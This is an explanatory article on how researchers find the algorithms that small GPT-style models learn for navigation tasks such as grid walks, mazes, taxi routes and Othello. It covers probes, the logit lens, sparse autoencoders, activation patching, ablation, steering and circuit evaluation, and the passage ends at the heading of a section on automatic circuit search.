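# How GPT-style language models represent positions and compute routes: finding the learned algorithm from activations and weights

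## What does it mean to find the algorithm a navigating network has learned?

A GPT-style language model is a neural network that receives a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. The symbols can represent things other than English text, such as walks on a grid, mazes and taxi rides. Researchers have trained small models on up to tens of millions of such sequences and compared the predictions with the true map. Many of these models choose a legal move almost every time, but that accuracy doesn't show how they choose it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

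Finding the algorithm means describing the steps between input and prediction in enough detail to identify which parts of the network carry out each step, and to say in advance what will happen if someone alters one of those parts.

### From tokens to a prediction

GPT models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In navigation tasks, a token is typically a place or a compass direction. An embedding layer replaces each token with a learned vector of numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The smallest GPT-2 architecture uses vectors of 768 numbers and passes them through 12 layers.

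The vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream itself does no processing, and Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel through which a component in layer 2 can pass a result to one in layer 9.

Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions, always from earlier positions to later ones or within the same position. A head's query-key part selects where to copy from: it compares the vector at the current position with the vector at each permitted position and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. The output-value part fixes what the head copies from there and in what form it lands in the residual stream. If xⱼ is the vector at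 position j, the head adds this at position i:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ, where the weights Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ)

The formula leaves out a scaling constant. The matrices W_Q and W_K appear only in the attention weights, and W_O and W_V appear only in the copied content, so researchers can study the two halves of a head separately.

The other component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating stored facts in transformers, describes a common interpretation of the MLP layer as a key-value store, in which certain patterns in the vector act as keys and the layer writes out the corresponding values. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because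 they had had much less success understanding them.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts all the matrices so that the true next token gets a higher probability. Training includes no instruction to keep track of a position, so if the network does so, it is because this helped with the prediction.

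### Three ways to write a map as text

The first format is a walk with named nodes. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) generated a million random walks of 120 steps on a 4×4 grid, written as alternating node names and compass moves, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef…". The two-letter names are arbitrary and change with every walk, so a model can learn how grids work in general but has to work out from the walk itself that "cd" is east of "ab".

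In the maze format, the text lists the connections before any movement. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, gave their models every open passage as a pair of neighbouring cells, in shuffled order, followed by an origin and a target. The model had to write out the cells of the shortest path. Each cell is a single token, so (1,3) and (1,4) start out as unrelated symbols to the model, even though a person sees at once that they are adjacent.

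The route format gives the model the least information about the map. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns each Manhattan taxi ride into an origin, a destination, a string of turns such as "N NW NE E", and an end token. The text doesn't name the intersections along the way or list any streets. The city is the same for every ride, so any information the model has about the city's 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets must be stored in its weights. In the other two formats, the map is new each time, and the model must assemble it from the prompt.

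All these researchers trained their models from scratch, and the models are tiny by current standards. The two that Ivanitskiy and colleagues analysed most closely have about 1.2 million and 9.6 million parameters. This setup gives researchers control. They know the true map, so they can check any claim about the model's internal position against it. They also choose the whole training set. Fresh names prevent a model from recalling a particular walk, and Vafa and colleagues kept every origin-destination pair in their test set out of the training set. Researchers can also write two prompts that differ in a single turn and compare what happens inside the model. Hardly any of this is possible with a commercial model trained on much of the internet. However, a result about a 4×4 grid may hold only for 4×4 grids.

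### One prompt, four algorithms

The walk "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh NORTH" goes round a square, so the next node is ab. At least four procedures might produce a model's answer.

The crudest algorithm is to return to the previous node. A single attention head could do this. At the final token, NORTH, its query-key part puts its weight on the token three places back, ef, and its output-value part copies that name, raising its logit. This gives the answer ef, which is wrong.

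Path integration, a term from the study of animal navigation, means working out the current position by adding up the moves made so far. If EAST is (1, 0) and NORTH is (0, 1), the four moves are (1, 0), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which sum to (0, 0). The walker is back at the start, which is named ab. To produce that name, the network must both add up the moves and map the resulting position to its name.

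If the network stored a map, it would have assigned each name a position as the name came up: ab at (0, 0), cd at (1, 0), ef at (1, −1), gh at (0, −1). To answer, it would look up the name at the position north of gh. The map has to be more than a list of steps already taken, because the pair "gh NORTH" occurs nowhere earlier in the walk and a search for a matching pair would find nothing to copy.

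Last, the network might have memorised sequences. If the same walk was in the training data, the network could recall it. Giving the nodes new names in every walk prevents this, but the network could still memorise that after EAST, SOUTH, WEST, NORTH the answer is the name four nodes back. A table of such patterns is feasible for short loops, because there are only 256 sequences of four compass words. It soon becomes infeasible for longer loops, because a node on a 4×4 grid has three exits on average, so the number of possible walks roughly triples with each further move.

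| Procedure | After "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh NORTH" | After "ab EAST cd WEST" |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the previous node | ef (wrong) | ab |
| Path integration | ab | ab |
| Lookup in a stored map | ab | ab |
| Memorised sequences | ab, if training covered the pattern | ab, if training covered the pattern |

Even the crude rule gives the right answer on the short prompt, so a researcher who tested only there-and-back walks would see a perfect score without learning which procedure produced it. A model could plausibly use the crude rule, since Baumgartner and colleagues found heads that act like it in a model that handles longer walks in another way. The square eliminates only one candidate. Testing more prompts can't distinguish path integration from map lookup, because both are correct and therefore give the same answer to every question.

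A table of memorised patterns and a procedure that adds up moves may still fail on different inputs, which is why so many of the experiments use inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. For example, a path can include four steps east in a row on a 5×5 grid but not on a 4×4 one. If a model trained on the 4×4 grid is tested on the 5×5 grid, a table would have no entry for such a path, while a procedure that adds up moves could still work. Failing such a test is informative, but passing it rules out some possible algorithms without establishing which one the model learned.

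Scores for legal moves are weaker evidence than scores for the correct node, since several moves are usually legal. In an extreme case from Vafa and colleagues, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and a "model" that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Poor behaviour is also ambiguous. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that a model with an accurate map can make illegal turns because it sometimes fails to track its position.

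### World models, and how they fit

The map in the third procedure is what researchers call a world model, a term that has caused much confusion. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning sense, in which a world model predicts how an environment will change in response to an agent's actions. Engineers often build this kind as a separate module. Interpretability researchers use the term for a model of the world that forms inside a network trained only to predict.

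Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer the most exact version of this second sense. Let w be a state of the world, such as a walker's situation on a grid, and α(w) the text that records it. Let f₁ be the part of the network up to some layer, so that f₁(α(w)) is the activation there. The network contains a world model if a simple function g, for instance a linear one, satisfies

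g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world such as the walker's coordinates. Reading the coordinates off the activations then gives the same result as reading them off the grid. In practice the equality only has to hold approximately.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is learned only if no equally simple function computes the description directly from the input. This condition can exclude a lot in grid walks. For example, the distance travelled east of the start is the number of EASTs minus the number of WESTs, which is a linear function of the input tokens, so a linear readout of it is little evidence of what the network has computed. The model is emergent only if the description cannot be read just as simply from the output, as it could be if the network were trained to print coordinates. The model is causal if the description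 determines some aspect of what the network produces. Li and colleagues do not include accuracy among these conditions, and they point out that a table of move sequences could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, though it would be odd to call the table a model of the game.

Beckmann and colleagues take two conditions from the philosophical literature. The representation must have the structure of the thing it represents, and the system must use that structure. For the navigation studies, a workable definition of a world model is therefore an internal representation that preserves the structure of the environment and that the network uses.

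Such a representation has to fit into the residual stream, which may not have room to keep every part of it separate. Vafa's larger models have 1,600 dimensions for 4,580 intersections. If each intersection has its own direction in that space, the directions cannot all be at right angles. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were often active together, but stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles, when each was rarely active. This overlap causes interference. If the directions for two intersections have a cosine of 0.2, a full-strength signal for one also registers as a signal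 of strength 0.2 for the other, and enough of these false signals can add up to a wrong position.

### Present, used, explained

Suppose a model answers ab to the square walk, and someone says it has a map. They could be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is present in the activations. For example, we can recover the walker's position, (0, 0), from the activations at NORTH. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple function trained to predict the position from the activations. But the network may not use the information a probe recovers. Li and colleagues describe a network with a perfect world model in one part of its activations and later layers that read only the other part. This is a real danger in large vector spaces, where a linear map can often find a fact about the world that the network never uses.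 *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats ordinary probes as evidence of what can be decoded, and as evidence about mechanism only once researchers have used the directions they find to intervene on the model.

If the model uses the information, its answer should change when the information does. For example, if we change the internal position from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and leave the text alone, the answer should move from ab to cd. One way to make such a change is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. But an edit can also disturb the output by damaging something the network needs for every prediction, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that an activation can shift a later readout whatever it represents. Good evidence therefore requires the answer to change to cd, not just to something other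 than ab.

The strongest claim is that we know which heads collect the moves, where the network combines them, and how a later layer gets from a position to a name. A model can pass both earlier tests while most of these steps remain unknown. Baumgartner and colleagues identified a component in the first layers of their random-walk model that handles single moves, and a coordinate representation much later in the network. They could not explain how the network gets from one to the other, and they describe the layers in between as largely a black box.

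## How can a position be read from a model's activations?

At NORTH, the last token of the square walk, a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 has a vector of 768 numbers at every layer. If the network tracks the walker, the position (0, 0) must be encoded somewhere in these vectors, but the numbers are unlabeled. Methods for finding the position differ mainly in how much the researcher has to decide beforehand. A linear probe can only find a quantity the researcher chose to look for, while a sparse autoencoder doesn't require that choice but leaves the researcher to work out what it found.

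### Fitting a probe

To fit a linear probe for coordinates, researchers run the network on thousands of walks and save the activation h at one layer after each step, together with the walker's true coordinates y. They leave the network as it is and fit only a matrix W and a vector b, so that the prediction

ŷ = Wh + b

comes as close as possible to y. Ordinary least squares minimises the squared errors. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ‖W‖², that keeps the weights small. Each row of W is a direction in the activation space, and one of them is the direction along which the predicted east coordinate increases. Researchers repeat the fit for every layer, because a position may become readable only after several layers have processed the moves. They then score each probe on walks that it has not seen:

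R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average position ȳ has an R² of 0. Values in between can be misleading. For example, on a 4×4 grid whose cells are all equally common, an R² of 0.5 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.8 cells along each axis, which is small enough to locate the walker in roughly the right part of the grid.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of layer, maze cell and one of the four directions. To get a yes-or-no answer, they counted a wall as present if the dot product of the probe and the activation exceeded 0.5. They took every activation from a single token, the marker that opens the path, because it is the last token of the prompt and its activations can contain information from all the earlier tokens.

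Probes typically go wrong by using anything that correlates with their target. For example, if every walk starts in the south-west corner, the walker's average position drifts north-east as the walk goes on, so a probe can predict position partly from the number of moves made so far.

Difference-in-means directions require less fitting. For each place v, take the average activation c_v over all the moments when the walker is there, then subtract the average c̄ over all places:

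u_v = c_v − c̄

Nearest-centroid decoding assigns a new activation h to the place v whose average activation c_v is closest to h, as measured by ‖h − c_v‖.

This method's main weakness is that the average for a position also includes anything that tends to accompany that position. For example, a walker who is back at the start of a grid walk has always made an even number of moves, because every step east needs a step west to cancel it and every step north needs a step south. The direction for (0, 0) will therefore include any information the network keeps about the number of moves being even. The remedy is to compare walks that are alike in other respects, for instance by averaging only over walks of the same length. Beckmann and colleagues did something similar when they looked for a direction-to-goal signal in the taxi model. They first subtracted each intersection's own average so that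 the intersection's identity would not affect the result.

With two conditions, there is a simple relation between the two methods. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations and Σ is the covariance within each condition, the least-squares probe points along

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The probe starts from the difference in means and turns away from directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. This can improve prediction, but the network may not write the information along the new direction. In the taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues found that the methods read the position about equally well. Nearest-centroid decoding identified the current intersection with up to 99.7% accuracy, and a linear probe with 98.1%. The methods differed much more when used to edit the position. Difference-in-means edits produced the intended next turn in 93% of 200 test scenes, and edits along probe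 directions did so in at most 59%.

### What a probe can find without a map

If a network is trained on a single 4×4 grid, a probe that recovers the coordinates almost perfectly on new walks is weaker evidence of a map than it appears. The grid has only 16 places. If their average activations are linearly independent, which is easy in 768 dimensions, a linear probe can send them to any 16 points. We could assign the places random coordinates and fit a probe that recovers those just as well. Testing on new walks won't reveal this, because the new walks visit the same 16 places.

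For a stricter test, the researcher holds out places as well as walks, for example by fitting the probe on 12 of the 16 cells and testing it on the other four. The probe can locate those four only if their activations lie where the layout of the other 12 implies they should.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The paper studied grammar, and its control task gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On a grid, the equivalent control task is to give each cell random coordinates and keep them fixed across all walks. With 16 cells, a linear probe would probably do as well on the random coordinates as on the true ones. Its selectivity would then be near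 zero, and its accuracy would be evidence that the activations distinguish the cells, but not that they arrange them as a grid.

Shuffling the labels across examples is a cruder check. It removes any rule that could carry over to new data, so a score above chance points to a fault in the experiment, such as test data leaking into training. In the taxi model, a probe choosing among 4,516 intersections was right 0.03% of the time with shuffled labels, about as often as by guessing.

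The remaining control is to probe an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues fitted a linear map from each intersection's difference-in-means direction to its latitude and longitude, using 80% of the intersections, and tested it on the other 20%. R² was 0.988 for both coordinates at layer 6 of the trained network, compared with 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude in a network with the same architecture but random weights.

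Activations from a network with random weights can explain about half the variance in intersections' coordinates, probably because the input already contains information about location. Each ride begins with its origin and destination, and in rides like those used for training the two are typically only about nine moves apart, although the route between them wanders. Neighbouring intersections therefore tend to occur in rides with similar origins and destinations, so their average activations are similar even if the network only mixes its inputs at random. Without this comparison, a researcher could easily mistake an R² of 0.5 from a trained network for evidence that it had learned a rough map. In the taxi model, training reduced the unexplained share of the variance from about half to 1.2%. Beckmann and colleagues do not claim on this evidence that the network uses the coordinates.

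### Othello and the choice of labels

These controls guard against false positives. A probe can also miss information that the network represents if its labels use different categories from the network's. The best-known example comes from a board game.

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small GPT, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. The model never saw a board, yet almost all the moves it predicted were legal. The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer, which can compute non-linear functions, got under 2% wrong on the trained network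 and about a quarter wrong on an untrained one. These results suggested that the model represented the board, but not linearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, because Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players in turn. With the new labels, linear probes classified more than 99% of squares correctly in the later layers.

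The reason is a piece of arithmetic. The colour of a disc depends on two facts together:

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | the player to move | black |
| Black | the opponent | white |
| White | the player to move | white |
| White | the opponent | black |

If m is +1 for a piece owned by the player to move and −1 for one owned by the opponent, and s is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, then the piece's colour is m × s, with +1 for black. No weighted sum of m and s gives that product. If the four combinations of m and s are equally common, the best linear prediction of colour is zero for all of them. A hidden layer can easily compute the product, so the non-linear probes were computing it themselves.

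A linear probe can therefore fail even when the information is present, and a non-linear probe can succeed by doing a calculation that the network hasn't done. In navigation, for example, a network that stored the next street as "left" or "right" of the walker's heading would appear not to represent direction if it were probed for north and south.

Researchers still disagree about what can be inferred about the algorithm from a readable board. In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), jylin04, Karvonen and colleagues argued that the model works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features, which they took as stronger evidence that the models learn the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues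 were less favourable in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They fine-tuned Othello models to reconstruct the board and found that incorrect reconstructions often still allowed the right next moves, as if the model distinguished boards mainly when their legal moves differed.

Some of this disagreement comes from comparing the steps that compute a board with the resulting board. A model can compute a board with a set of local rules, and a probe can then read that board with high accuracy because it detects only the result. The grouping by legal moves is a more serious objection, since it concerns whether the board is complete. Beckmann and colleagues (2026) respond with evidence from the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal moves have similar representations but can still be distinguished almost every time. This shows that one network can have both the grouping and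 an accurate map, but it doesn't settle how complete Othello-GPT's board is.

### Reading without position labels

If the wrong labels can hide a board, it is worth having methods that don't start from labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest of them. Take n activations, subtract their average h̄, and compute the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of C are the principal components, and each eigenvalue gives the variance along its component. Plotting the activations along the first two components sometimes shows a recognisable grid. The eigenvalues also show how many dimensions contain most of a representation's variance. In the taxi model, 244 of the 1,600 dimensions account for 90% of the variance among the intersection directions.

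PCA ranks directions by variance, which need not be related to position. The largest components may reflect the last token or the length of the walk so far, while the coordinates are in, for example, the twentieth and twenty-first. A plot that looks like a map isn't conclusive either, because PCA may place locations in roughly their true order if nearby ones have similar activations for any reason. Even an untrained network can produce a partial map this way.

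The logit lens uses the network's own vocabulary. Normally only the final vector goes through the last layer normalisation (LN), which rescales it, and the unembedding matrix W_U. The logit lens sends the vector from an intermediate layer ℓ through the same two steps:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U LN(h_ℓ)

On the square walk, this would show the layer at which ab overtakes the other names. In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar applied the method to a 12-layer chess model, using the first ten moves of 1,000 games. By layer 9, the median cosine similarity between the intermediate and final logits had reached 0.92. In one position, the square the model eventually chose for a bishop was visible as early as layer 2. The method shows when an answer forms. Davis and Sukthankar deliberately did not examine how the model represents the board.

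The logit lens can show only what the vocabulary can express. The taxi format has tokens for turns but not for the intersections along the way, so the lens can show which turns score highest for a vector but can't directly name the place. It also misses information that an early layer stores in a form the unembedding matrix can't yet decode. Beckmann and colleagues compared the lens with a linear probe on legal turns, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed turns and false ones. At layer 18, the probe scored 0.989 and the lens 0.937. By layer 28, both scored 0.999.

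The tuned lens is meant to close this gap. It uses a linear "translator" for each layer, trained to predict the last layer's output from that layer's activations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues used one to see when their maze models encode information about neighbouring cells. But researchers fit translators to data, as they do probes, so a translator can pick up correlations that the later layers don't use.

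Direct logit attribution divides the answer among the components. Because the final residual stream is a sum, the logit of a token t is roughly a sum too:

logit_t ≈ Σ_c w_t · LN(o_c)

o_c is the output of component c, w_t is the unembedding vector for t, and LN scales each component's output by the same factor as the full stream. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Ivanitskiy and colleagues measured each head's output along the correct token's unembedding vector minus the average vector for all other tokens. They used the scores to choose which heads to study more closely and described the analysis as correlational.

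Davis and Sukthankar call their procedure direct logit attribution, but they unembed the whole residual stream at each layer, which is the logit lens. The difference matters for crediting a particular head. Suppose a head in layer 2 does the path integration by adding up the moves on the square walk, and a head in layer 9 uses the sum to copy the name ab. Direct logit attribution credits the layer 9 head with the answer. The layer 2 head may score almost nothing, because its output affects the answer only through later components.

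### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is active:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre, so each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. The dictionary is usually much larger than the activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used SAEs with eight times as many features as dimensions, which for a vector of 768 numbers would mean 6,144 features. In its classic form, training minimises

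L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where the columns of W_dec have a fixed length, so that the SAE can't shrink the penalty by making the activations small and the columns long. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second makes every active feature costly. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

Neither term involves coordinates, walls or discs, so an SAE needs no labels chosen in advance. A researcher labels a feature afterwards by looking at the moments when it is most active. If the walker is in the top row each time, for example, the researcher might name the feature "top row". In maze models, researchers have found features for individual connections in this way.

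Arora and colleagues list several known faults of SAEs. The reconstruction is imperfect, and the part left over has no interpretation. Features also split one concept across several dictionary entries, and absorb one another. On a grid, absorption could mean that a "top row" feature is inactive in the corner because a separate "north-east corner" feature covers that case. Anyone who trusted the "top row" label would then wrongly conclude that the walker had left the top row. Coordinates seem especially hard to capture, since the penalty favours a few active features and may break a smooth quantity into patches. *Methodological disaster zone*, an essay on Stanford's website, discusses the further complaints that training SAEs is more art than science and that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts.

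An SAE can still be a good source of hypotheses. Beckmann and colleagues first noticed features sensitive to the goal's direction in an exploratory SAE, then went back to labelled rides and differences in means to extract and measure the signal.

### Neurons, directions or features

SAEs became popular because individual neurons, the hidden units of the MLP layers, often respond to several apparently unrelated things. In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons are almost enough to explain how an eight-billion-parameter model makes verbs agree with their subjects, a circuit as small as those built from SAE features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Cammarata,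 their colleague at the company Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main function. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that this defines a single meaning too loosely, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he doubts anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Directions remain the natural unit for a walker's position, because the residual stream has no neurons of its own. Neurons are more promising for finding which parts of the MLP layers compute the position.

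## How can one test whether the model uses what has been read?

A probe can read (0, 0) from the activations at NORTH, but testing whether the network uses that position takes an intervention.

### Swapping one activation

The standard method, activation patching, needs two prompts that are as similar as possible but have different answers. These two grid walks differ only in the third move:

| | Walk | Final position | Next node |
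|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | ab EAST cd SOUTH ef WEST gh NORTH | (0, 0) | ab |
| Contrasting | ab EAST cd SOUTH ef SOUTH gh NORTH | (1, −1) | ef |

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean walk and saves its activations, then runs it on the contrasting walk and records the output. The third run repeats the contrasting walk, but the researcher replaces one activation, such as the residual stream at NORTH after layer 6, with its saved value from the clean walk.

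The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, LD = logit(ab) − logit(ef), which is positive when the network prefers ab. The normalised effect of the patch is

effect = (LD_patched − LD_contrasting) / (LD_clean − LD_contrasting)

With invented values of 4.0 for the clean run, −3.0 for the contrasting run and 2.6 for the patched run, the effect is (2.6 + 3.0) / (4.0 + 3.0) = 0.8, so swapping one activation restored 80% of the preference for ab. The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the full preference.

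Researchers usually repeat the patch at every layer and token position. Before the first layer, the two walks differ only at the third move, so patching the stream there gives an effect of 1 and patching it at NORTH gives 0. After the last layer, the effects are reversed, because the network predicts the next node from the vector at NORTH alone. Information about the changed move reaches the end of the walk in the layers where the effect shifts from one position to the other.

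The choice of contrasting walk determines what the experiment can detect. Both walks contain the same names and end in NORTH, so the components that recognise a compass word or predict that a name comes next do the same thing in both runs, and patching can't find them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, regard this selectivity as the method's great advantage, but one that can mislead anyone who forgets what their prompts hold constant. The crude rule of returning to the previous node gives ef on both walks, so a patch that restores ab can't be doing so by restoring that rule.

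Such pairs are hard to produce in bulk for ordinary text. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for circuit analysis, calls this the practical bottleneck that has largely confined the field to a few standard tasks. On a grid, however, a short program can generate thousands.

### Sufficient and necessary components

One can also patch in the other direction, from the contrasting run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and it tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Patching from the clean run into the contrasting one, which they call denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

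Suppose one head supplies the walker's east–west coordinate and another supplies the north–south coordinate. The clean position is (0, 0) and the contrasting one is (1, −1). If we copy only the clean east–west coordinate into the contrasting run, the position becomes (0, −1), which is still not the position of ab. Neither head is sufficient by itself. If we instead copy the contrasting east–west coordinate into the clean run, the position becomes (1, 0) and the answer should change to cd. Copying the contrasting north–south coordinate should change it to gh. Each head is therefore necessary, and general damage would be unlikely to produce exactly these two wrong answers.

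Now suppose that each of two heads supplies the whole position and that later layers need only one of them. Either clean patch restores ab, but neither contrasting patch removes it. If A and B are the two heads and C is a later component that reads them, the two directions find different things:

| Circuit | Patching clean into contrasting finds | Patching contrasting into clean finds |
|---|---|---|
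| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

An unchanged output doesn't always mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, says it does. In the first row, for example, patching the clean east–west coordinate may leave the top answer unchanged even though the head supplies half of the position.

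### Removing a component

Ablation asks whether a component matters at all. The researcher removes its contribution and has to put something in its place.

Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros, which may be far from its usual values. For example, a head's output along some direction might always be between 9 and 11, where only the variation around 10 depends on the walk and later layers have adapted to the constant. Setting the output to zero removes the information about the walk, but it also shifts the stream by about 10, far more than any walk would. If the answer is then wrong, either change could be responsible. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes an interpretability library, warns that patching can push activations out of distribution, especially zero ablation.

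Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over many inputs, in this case 10, and so preserves the constant. But the average can still be a state that never occurs in the model. On a 4×4 grid, for example, the average of all 16 positions is the corner shared by the four central cells, where no walker ever stands.

Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from another real input. The network does produce each substituted value, although its combination with the rest of the run may be new. Patching from the contrasting walk into the clean one is a resample ablation with a carefully chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it over zero and mean ablation in most situations.

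Baumgartner and colleagues tested when their random-walk model stops needing the earlier compass words by replacing the states at those words with zeros. If the model still answers correctly, it didn't need those states. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because either the missing moves or the unfamiliar zeros could have caused it.

### Following one connection

Patching a head changes the input of every later component, so a large effect doesn't reveal which of them use its output. Path patching limits the change to one receiver. The input to a late component B is a sum of earlier outputs, so the researcher can replace just the part that comes from A:

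x_B′ = x_B − o_A(clean) + o_A(contrasting)

B then runs on x_B′ while every other component receives its clean input from A. Suppose a head in layer 2 adds up the moves and a head in layer 9 copies the name. If patching the path between them has no effect but patching the layer 2 head does, the sum must reach the answer by another path, perhaps through an MLP layer that converts it into a different form. Researchers can also patch only the layer 9 head's query to test whether the sum determines where that head attends rather than what it copies.

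This extra precision can matter a great deal. Zhang and Nanda tried to recover a circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The original circuit includes three "name mover" heads that copy the answer, but patching whole heads found at most one of them. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the full circuit had required path patching and extensive manual inspection.

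### Steering as a test

A patch can only insert states from some other run. Steering adds a direction that the researcher has calculated:

h′ = h + αu

To change the walker's position inside the model from (0, 0) to (1, 0), one could take u to be the average activation at (1, 0) minus the average at (0, 0). Adding u should produce cd, and adding the corresponding vector for (0, −1) should produce gh. A random vector of the same length should produce neither, which controls for the effect of simply disturbing the activations. The strength α has to be chosen carefully, because too small a value has no effect and too large a value pushes the activations far from any the model normally produces.

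Beckmann and colleagues' teleportation test shifts the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination and checks the next turn. They also removed the signal for the direction of the goal. The taxi still made legal turns but had much more trouble reaching distant destinations, a selective failure that is hard to attribute to general damage.

Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that earlier layers normally write information there. This limitation leads to one of the main disputes about these methods.

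### What makes a good circuit?

Identifying important heads is not enough to establish a circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) proposes three standards for evaluating a proposed circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit C, and let N be the whole network.

- C is faithful if F(C) is close to F(N).
- C is complete if, for every subset K of C, F(C without K) is close to F(N without K).
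- C is minimal if, for every component v in C, there is some subset K of the other components such that removing v from "C without K" makes a large difference to F.

A completeness test detects circuits that leave out a duplicate component. If two heads each supply the position and a proposed circuit includes only one, the circuit is still faithful because one head is enough. But if researchers remove that head from both the circuit and the network, the circuit fails while the network still answers ab. A full test would remove every subset of the circuit's heads, but 20 heads have about a million subsets, so researchers can only sample them. Many studies test only the first standard, faithfulness. Heimersheim and Nanda say that they and much of the literature typically don't claim to have found the smallest possible circuit.

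Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give faithfulness as a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component has its contrasting value. The formula is the same as for patching, except that the researcher now keeps a whole set of components clean. With the invented values from the grid walks, a circuit that produces a logit difference of 3.3 has a faithfulness of (3.3 + 3.0) / 7.0 = 0.9.

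### Searching for circuits automatically

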